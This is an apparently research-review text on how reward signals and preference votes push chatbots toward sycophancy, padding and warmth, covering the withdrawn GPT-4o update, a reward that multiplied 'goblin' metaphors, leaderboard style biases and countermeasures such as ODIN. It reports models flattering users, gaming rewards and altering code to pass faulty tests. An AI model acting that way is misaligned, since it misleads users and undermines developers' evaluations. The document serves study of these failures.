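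Random assignment makes these tests much better evidence than complaints or praise from users who volunteer them. But engagement is still a proxy, so the live tests can show that a new model made people use the characters more, but not that people were better off or better informed. Version 7 did worse on standard benchmarks than the Llama model it started from, scoring 50.5% instead of 68.0% on a test of difficult mathematics. That loss may not matter much to someone chatting with a fictional character, but it would matter in a general assistant.

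### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar reward had more public consequences at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy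 in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This explanation fits the experiments at Meta, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company reported no results from training the model without the new reward, and no figures for reply length or emotional words. The incident is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's tests missed a serious change in style, but weaker evidence about which signal caused the change.

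The update did well in OpenAI's comparison with real users and in most of the offline evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with employees that people in the live test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the update was too eager to keep conversations going. Having a control group did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model, because OpenAI compared the two groups on approval and use, and the sycophantic model did better on both.

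Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new models early. It also committed to blocking a release over personality or reliability problems, even when the live test looks good.

Some users preferred the warmer style and kept asking for it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from people who found its successor cold. By OpenAI's figures, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that could be about 100,000 people. The same month, the company updated GPT-5.2 Instant to have a more measured tone and put the most important information first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. Those aims are close to Grice's maxims, but in the announcement, OpenAI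 didn't say how much the replies changed.

### A reward that multiplied goblins

OpenAI's best-documented case of word inflation is its models' habit of using metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. *Where the goblins came from*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, traces the habit to a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but it turned out to favour creature metaphors.

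After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other replies. To find the cause, researchers compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward used to train the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

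The habit also spread to models without the Nerdy instructions, and mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded some playful answers that happened to mention creatures, the model wrote more such answers, and developers then used some of its answers as examples for further training. The data for GPT-5.5 contained many of these examples, and the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option.

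The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to suppress these words in Codex, its coding tool.

A reward for sounding warm could increase a model's use of emotional words such as "sorry" and "wonderful", just as a reward increased the use of "goblin" in OpenAI's model. A stray "goblin" does little harm, and employees noticed the word because it is so rare in ordinary answers. People would be much slower to notice extra emotional words. Even with "goblin", OpenAI first measured its use only because a safety researcher who had seen a few examples asked to include it in a check of the model's verbal habits.

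### Loops without retraining

A model can also exploit a score while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. The model revises its drafts in response to feedback, so each draft can move closer to whatever earns a good score. In experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2024, a language model that revised its posts this way made them more engaging and also more toxic. This resembles BlenderBot's results, where selecting for replies that drew any answer seemed to increase controversial and unfriendly replies.

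*Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of how models learn from rewards, describes loops in which the same model writes text and scores it. The scores can then rise while the text gets no better. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), adds that the feedback can build up over a conversation, as it would if a chatbot kept repeating whatever had pleased the user so far.

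Newer models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks with some incorrect test cases and let them revise their code after seeing the results. Even the latest models it tested often changed their code to satisfy the incorrect tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced some of this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Such errors would be harder to spot in a revised message of sympathy.

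A deployed chatbot can go through a slower version of this loop when its developers revise its instructions. *SAGE* (2026) describes such a method for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each cycle, the company collects conversations with real users, and the method proposes new versions of Ash's prompt. Clinicians review up to three of these versions before the company tests them on users. The main measure of success is how many people come back the next day.

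Before promoting a prompt, the company behind Ash excludes any candidates that do worse on offline tests for safety or sycophancy. OpenAI had no such sycophancy test for its April 2025 update. Ash's tests catch only the faults they measure, so a prompt could pass them and still bring people back by making Ash more talkative or more effusive.

### Return visits as a proxy for value

Return visits seem a better target than hearts or long answers, because people have to find a chatbot worth opening again before they return. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

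The same page points out that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Fewer return visits could be a sign of this too. The traveller who missed her train to Leeds gets everything she needs from a ten-word reply and may have no reason to open the assistant the next day, which would count as a failure on next-day retention.

Commercial pressure can lead a company to give a metric more weight. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

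People who use a chatbot heavily don't necessarily benefit from it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that using it harmed them, because people who were already lonely may have turned to it more often.

Slingshot AI's *SAGE* defends retention as an adequate proxy because people who used Ash more also improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about depression symptoms. But feeling better might have made people more willing to keep using Ash, and the correlation comes from use under earlier prompts. A new prompt that brought people back by making them feel dependent would raise retention without the improvement that used to accompany it.

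Ash's developers avoided using the PHQ-9 as their target because filling it in is a burden and many people drop out before the end. But they could still check their proxy by giving the questionnaire to a random sample of users under the old and new prompts, following up those who stopped using Ash, and seeing whether the prompt with better retention also reduced symptoms.

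## Audits of human votes and model judges

OpenAI and Meta could see which version of a model their users preferred, but not why. People may vote for a long, cheerful reply because it answers the question better, or because they like long, cheerful replies. An audit tries to separate these reasons by collecting many votes on pairs of replies and estimating how much of each model's success comes from style. The votes can come from people or from a language model acting as a judge.

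### Separating style from content

Most audits start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. The audit adds a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here σ is the logistic function, z is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. Logistic regression estimates the strengths and γ together from the votes. Setting z to zero then predicts how often A would win if the replies had the same style.

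In an invented example, voters compare two railway assistants. The first writes 150 words where the second writes 50, and it also sounds warmer. Its strength is 0.3 lower than the second's, but its length adds 0.4 and its warmth adds 0.3. The total is 0.4, so it wins σ(0.4), or 60%, of the votes. With both style terms set to zero, it would win σ(−0.3), or 43%. An audit that measured length but not warmth would count the 0.3 from warmth as part of the first assistant's strength and report a 50% tie.

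The regression works only if a model's style varies from reply to reply. If one assistant always wrote exactly three times as much as the other, an audit could not tell from the votes how much of the result was due to quality and how much to length. Real models write more on some prompts than on others, so an audit can compare how their longer and shorter replies do.

### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

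AlpacaEval is an automated test with 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's replies with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its reply. The designers originally didn't control for length because people in their data also tended to prefer longer replies. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could exploit the judge's bias more than they probably could have exploited people's.

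Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the difference)

The tanh function flattens out as it approaches 1, so a reply one standard deviation longer than the baseline's counts as 0.76 and a reply two standard deviations longer counts as 0.96. Each tested model has its own length coefficient, φ. Removing the length term gives the length-controlled win rate.

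To see how easily a developer could change each score, the team told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
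| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

A one-sentence instruction changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points but its adjusted score by 10. For Mixtral, the adjustment removed almost all of the effect. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from the verbose prompt, either because the regression missed some of the judge's bias or because the extra detail improved its answers.

The adjustment also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The Arena votes still reflected any preference people have for longer replies. If the judge had favoured length only as much as people do, adjusting its scores alone should have made the two rankings less alike. The increase therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than people do, though it falls just short of the usual threshold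 for significance (p = 0.07).

An older version of GPT-4 that gave short replies rose 20 places. The models that fell furthest were mostly open ones that had been through preference training. One of them, which used best-of-16 selection, dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that developers of open models had exploited the length bias.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

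On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, added style terms to its ranking. *Does style matter?* describes four: reply length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each term, the method divides the difference between the two replies by their total, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as a difference of 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. It then rescales these values to make the coefficients comparable.

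Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, a reply one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long replies tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then included part of the effect of length. Leaving any other feature out of an audit can cause the same error.

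| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Ranks exaggerate these changes because many models had similar scores, but the direction matters to anyone choosing a model. GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet without controls but ranked seven places behind it with them.

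Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also found that voters tended to choose longer replies. It analyses votes that people cast during their own conversations on the company's chat platform. One of the two displayed replies won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw figures, so part of the difference could come from better models writing more. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

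Scale AI also found that people preferred replies that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may read a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. An unmeasured factor could also explain why people prefer longer replies.

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard switched its default to the plain Bradley–Terry ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. This implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

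In May 2026, Arena added terms for two more biases, which it had found in votes cast during ongoing conversations. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies.

### Sentiment control

In 2025, Arena tested whether tone also affects votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. Arena then included tone and the number of emojis in the regression, alongside length and formatting.

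| Tone of reply | Tone of rival | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

Neutral replies lost to replies in every other tone except negative. When the team controlled for formatting, tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone still had a strong effect when the analysis included only tone and emojis.

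Arena calls the analysis observational because nobody assigned tones to replies at random, and cheerful replies may also tend to be better ones. The win rates in the table are especially prone to this problem because they don't adjust for which model wrote each reply. If a strong model happens to be cheerful, its wins raise the win rate for cheerful replies, even if the tone had no effect on the votes.

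Very negative replies did well, and Arena thinks they probably won when users had asked for an insult, with prompts such as "Roast me". A calm, factual reply to that prompt fails to do what the user asked, so the tone is part of the content. A regression with one coefficient for each tone doesn't account for this, because it treats tone as style whatever the request.

The classifier measures enthusiasm and friendliness and does not count emotional words. The results therefore show that voters favour an expressive tone, which would tend to reward adding more emotional words, but not how many it takes to win a vote.

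### Llama 4 and tuning for votes

The experimental Llama model whose ranking fell once sentiment was controlled for had already caused a dispute. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the second-place Chatbot Arena score of an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. A note in the announcement said that this version was optimised for conversation, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

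The Arena's operators responded that Meta's reading of their policy was not what they expected from model providers, and that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's contests with other models and added the downloadable version to the site, where it entered in 32nd place. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and one of its executives denied that the company had trained on test sets.

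The gap between second and 32nd place reflects every difference between the two versions, possibly including real improvements in conversation. But the experimental version fell under sentiment control, which suggests that its tone and emojis had won it some votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the month before the release. This gave the company many chances to choose a popular version, which amounts to best-of-n selection among whole models. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the ranking, partly because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

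In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new users vote. An 11-point gain raises the chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to only 51.6%. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model.

This addresses the concern about luck, a case of regressional Goodhart, but not the concern about style. If one of 27 variants wins because voters like its emojis, new voters will probably like them too, and more votes will confirm its high score. Whether that variant is a better model depends on whether the goal is to please voters or to inform them.

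Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a company that releases a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until voters have tested the public one. The policy still allows a company to test several private variants and release the one that voters like best.

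### Length in ratings of empathy

Length may also affect comparisons of chatbots and doctors. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, John Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum. Health professionals then rated both sets of answers without being told who had written them. They judged 45% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52.

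A regression could not separate empathy from length, because the doctors' and the chatbot's answers hardly overlapped in length. Three-quarters of the doctors' answers had no more than about 62 words, and three-quarters of the chatbot's had at least 168. The regression would therefore have to extrapolate to estimate how raters would have responded to a 200-word answer from a doctor.

Ayers and colleagues partly checked the effect of length by looking separately at the doctors' longer answers. These scored better on empathy than the doctors' answers in general but still below the chatbot's. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the check didn't compare answers of equal length, since a 62-word answer counted as long for a doctor but was less than a third of the chatbot's average.

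Some of the extra length may also have been necessary, because acknowledging a patient's worry takes more than one line. Still, warmth doesn't require a long reply, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models showed. A fairer comparison would give doctors and chatbots the same word limit and enough time to use it.

### Information mass in model judges

A judge that prefers long replies may be responding to the information in them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality that a judge sees in a reply into two parts:

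Quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply. The team estimates it with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the reply is given the instruction.

One study separated a reply's desirability from its information mass, and tested this division by changing GPT-4's replies and asking GPT-4 to compare them with its ordinary ones. Repeating the same reply three times added length but no information, and the repeated version won less than half the time. Replies full of broad, unrelated details also lost to ordinary replies with about the same information mass. Asking for detailed replies, without affecting desirability, raised both information mass and win rate, while asking for concise replies lowered both.

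The judge's preferences therefore depended on more than word count. But repetition and irrelevant detail are crude padding, and the team did not test padding that stays on the subject. Conditional entropy, like Xiao and colleagues' surprisal sum, generally grew with word count, and it doesn't measure whether the information is useful. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a reply with hundreds of words of reasoning, while people preferred the shorter one.

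To compare content at similar lengths, Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five sets of reference replies. Each set covers a 200-word range, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. Each tested reply is compared with a reference from its own range. The matching is only approximate, because a 30-word reply can be compared with one of 190 words.

DPO training still improved three sizes of the Tülu 2 model on this test, although it made their replies 39% to 45% longer. The largest model's win rate rose by 7.0 points with matched references and by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different references, but most of the gain seems not to have come from length.

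### Useful length and adjusted scores

The main objection to length control is that it removes useful length along with padding. Hu and colleagues provide a test. They asked GPT-4 for concise replies, detailed replies, and replies that were detailed, relevant and logical, which they call "quality enhancement". People and the GPT-4 judge then compared each kind with reference replies.

| Win rate | Concise | Detailed | Quality enhancement |
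|---|---|---|---|
| People, ordinary references | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Judge, raw | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Judge, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| People, references of similar length | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |

In the first row, the length-controlled score for concise replies is 24 points above the human win rate, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that the adjustment is unreliable. But people may also be biased towards length, and the adjusted score is meant to predict votes between replies of equal length. The last row is therefore a better comparison, and the error for concise replies there is 5.6 points.

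The error for quality enhancement is more serious. The length-controlled score rates these replies as slightly worse than GPT-4's ordinary ones, but people preferred them to references of similar length 59% of the time. The regression seems to have discounted some real quality because it came with extra words.

The padding model shows how this can happen. Suppose voters respond only to content, and padding varies half as much as content within each model's replies (s = 0.5). Longer replies still win more often because content adds length. The regression then estimates the value of each unit of length as 1/(1 + s), or 0.67, and subtracts it.

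| Change to a model's replies | Change in strength with voters | Change in length | Change in adjusted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one unit of content | +1 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Remove one unit of padding | 0 | −1 | +0.67 |

The adjusted score removes two-thirds of the credit for new content. A developer who optimised it would raise the score twice as much by cutting padding as by adding content, even though these voters care only about content. Cutting padding may well be worthwhile because it saves readers time, but the increase in score isn't based on how much time it saves.

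People can also exploit an adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues left GPT-4's replies intact where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The altered set won only 3.7% of comparisons. Because almost every loss involved a very short reply, a simple regression attributed the losses to length and gave the altered set an adjusted win rate of 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

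Controlling for length also assumes that a fair comparison is between replies of equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no single right length. Someone who asks about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences on a phone or several pages on a laptop. The paper suggests stating a word limit in the prompt and counting any reply that exceeds it as a loss.

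In a test that added a length limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 46% of the time and won 30% of its comparisons. Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10% of the time and won 39%. Stating a limit makes length part of what the user asked for, much as Grice's maxim of quantity does. However, each limit was the length of the shortest reply from three strong models, which may not be the length a user would want. A reply within the limit can also contain padding.

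Experiments could show more directly how much voters value extra words. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and says it hopes to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such a trial could show voters the same answer with and without padding, or with and without a useful explanation. Comparing the votes would separate a preference for length from a preference for information, at least for the kinds of reply tested, though a model trained on the adjusted score might write other kinds.

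## Tests of countermeasures

A leaderboard that controls for style corrects votes on replies that already exist. Correcting a score used in training is harder, because the model adapts to the corrected score. Developers can make the correction in the score itself, in the reward model, in the training process or in the task.

### Caps and penalties on the score

The simplest countermeasure charges the policy for every token:

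Corrected reward = r − α × length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this penalty in *ODIN*, with α as a constant chosen by trial. They trained many policies with different settings, had GPT-4 compare the replies with the starting model's, and looked for the best score each method achieved at a given average length. At equal length, the penalty gave better scores than plain training with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm.

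A constant α can become wrong as the policy changes, because the value that removes the correlation between reward and length, Cov(r, length) / Var(length), changes too. Suppose that in the padding model, the reward model gives padding half as much credit as content. The right α is then 0.83 when s = 0.5 and 0.60 when s = 4. If training raises s from 0.5 to 4, a developer who keeps α at 0.83 will penalise length too heavily.

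A cap limits how much reward a policy can earn:

Capped reward = max(−c, min(r, c))

Once the reward reaches the cap c, exploiting the reward model further earns nothing more. Chen and colleagues found that a well-chosen cap improved PPO's results at reply lengths close to the starting model's, but a cap as tight as 1 could prevent the policy from learning from good replies. A cap on a single metric, such as AURA's limit of 29 words, works in a similar way but still rewards padding up to the limit.

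### Corrections inside the reward model

Chen and colleagues' main proposal, ODIN, gives the reward model two outputs, q for quality and l for length. The model learns to predict people's preferences from the sum q + l, while also minimising

|corr(q, length)| − corr(l, length)

This expression reaches its minimum of −1 when q is uncorrelated with length and l is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. Developers then discard l and train the policy on q alone.

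The ordinary reward model had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.42 with length. ODIN reduced this to 0.01, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN outscored those trained with the ordinary reward model, even when the latter had length penalties and caps. Eight college students who compared replies of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

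ODIN still has some length bias despite the near-zero correlation. In the test data, people preferred the longer reply in 66% of pairs. ODIN chose correctly in 82% of those pairs, but in only 45% of the pairs where people preferred the shorter reply. It therefore chose the longer reply about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A correlation across all replies can miss this bias because it mixes replies to different prompts, whereas best-of-n selection compares replies to the same prompt.

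ODIN also relies on a correlation that measures straight-line relations, and length bias may not follow a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead:

1. Train an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias in place.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward from the reply's length alone.
3. Retrain the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Update the network as the reward model changes.

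The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too large for long replies.

Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates below are against the starting model on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and the brackets give the mean reply length in tokens.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer reply preferred | Accuracy, shorter reply preferred | Win rate, best-of-8 | Win rate, DPO |
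|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% (148) | 58.6% (254) |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% (144) | 57.7% (227) |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% (115) | 58.9% (244) |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% (125) | 62.2% (174) |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval can overrate short replies, so the last two columns could exaggerate the benefit. But the raw win rate after DPO was also higher with the fitted curve (67.3%) than with the ordinary reward model (61.7%), even though the replies were about a third shorter. This is better evidence of improvement because the judge's bias favours long replies.

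Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to make the whole distribution of rewards the same at every length. They sort replies into length bins and add a term to the reward model's training loss:

λ × Σ MMD(bin m, bin m′)

The sum covers every pair of bins, and λ sets its weight. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The method is called causal regularisation because a reward that would stay the same if only the length changed must have this property. However, a reward could have the property and still depend on length. In training, the method gave better win rates at a given length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

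If longer replies are better, equalising rewards across lengths removes some of the reward for true quality. A second version therefore compares preferred replies only with other preferred replies, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a different bias by planting the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones. After ordinary training, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled replies for 93% of test prompts. The first version cut that share to 63% and the second to 20%. Developers could sort replies by their share of emotional words in the same way, but a warm tone takes many forms and would probably be harder to remove than one fixed phrase.

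These methods all require retraining the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit an existing one. They give it verbose and concise versions of correct answers to the same mathematics questions and record its internal activations, the list of numbers from which it computes the reward. Subtracting the average for concise answers from the average for verbose ones gives a direction, which they scale to a length of 1 and call p. They then remove that direction from the activations h for every new reply:

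h′ = h − (p · h)p

For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (0, 1), h′ is (3, 0).

In a best-of-64 test, removing the direction reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-controlled win rates rose for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues also found that several recent reward models penalised long answers. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and the models now sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Removing the direction reduced this bias as well.

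Sycophancy was harder to correct. The reward models preferred a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The study did not test emotional language, which may pose the same difficulty because sympathy is sometimes part of a good answer.

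### Limits during training

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a heavier KL penalty stopped replies from growing too long, but it also kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered its win score. A KL penalty also offers little protection if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. In the same experiments, a stricter limit on the size of each PPO update worked better, adding about 2.5 points to the win score at a given length, though the best limit was harder to find once the reward also had a cap.

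Ensembles use several reward models, so that a policy has to satisfy all of them. One way to combine their scores is to take the lowest. Suppose three models give a padded reply 9, 8 and 3, and a plain reply 6, 6 and 5. The padded reply has the higher average, but the plain reply is preferred because it has the higher minimum. If the third model also overrates padding and gives the padded reply 8, that reply has both the higher average and the higher minimum. An ensemble can't correct a bias that all its members learned from the same preference data.

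*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies ensembles using a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues cite later work by Jacob Eisenstein and others, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Another approach is to stop each metric from rising past the point where it is useful, which Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a person's, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The team used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as the true reward. Training on either score alone first raised the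 true reward and then lowered it.

The best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate proxy points. A developer therefore can't assume that a length and a share of emotional words found to be safe in separate experiments will be safe together.

One version of the method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while holding each score at its target:

Minimise KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to average scoreᵢ = θᵢ for each score i

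The algorithm gives each score a weight, which rises when the score is below its target θᵢ and falls when the score is above it. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved the final evaluation. The test used a small model and no human ratings, so it is weak evidence about modern assistants.

The targets are expensive to find because developers have to train past the proxy points, or at least check the true reward repeatedly during a run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model. It repeats the search several times and uses the most cautious result.

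A policy can also meet a target for an average with a bad mixture of responses. If the target is 25 words, the policy could write 10 words half the time and 40 the other half, even if 25 words would suit most users better. Keeping the policy close to its starting point discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

### Stating a length in the task

The corrections so far leave the model to learn a suitable length from training. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also describes how to train a model to follow a limit stated in the prompt. The method takes a question with two replies that people have already compared and adds a word limit to the question. If the preferred reply has 80 words and the rejected one 50, a limit of 65 reverses the preference because the longer reply exceeds it. A second copy with a limit of 90 keeps the original preference because both replies fit. The model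 then trains by DPO on the original pairs and the new ones.

The table gives results for Llama 2 70B on the 802 prompts with stated limits. Any reply over the limit loses. The last column is the win rate divided by the share of replies within the limit.

| Training | Replies over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
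| DPO with stated limits | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

The win rate tripled almost entirely because the model kept its replies within the limits. Among replies that were short enough, the three versions did about equally well. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original length, the standard model exceeded almost all of them, while the model trained on stated limits exceeded fewer than 10%.

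Someone who doesn't state a length limit may see no benefit. On ordinary prompts, the new training lengthened the average reply from 211 to 220 words for Llama 2 70B and shortened it from 188 to 158 for Llama 3 8B. By asking one model for shorter or longer replies, the researchers also changed its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 23% to 29%, even though that score is meant to correct for length.

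### Reward bias substitution

A correction can change reply length exactly as its designer intended and still make replies worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran training four times for each of three values of λ.

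| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reply length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

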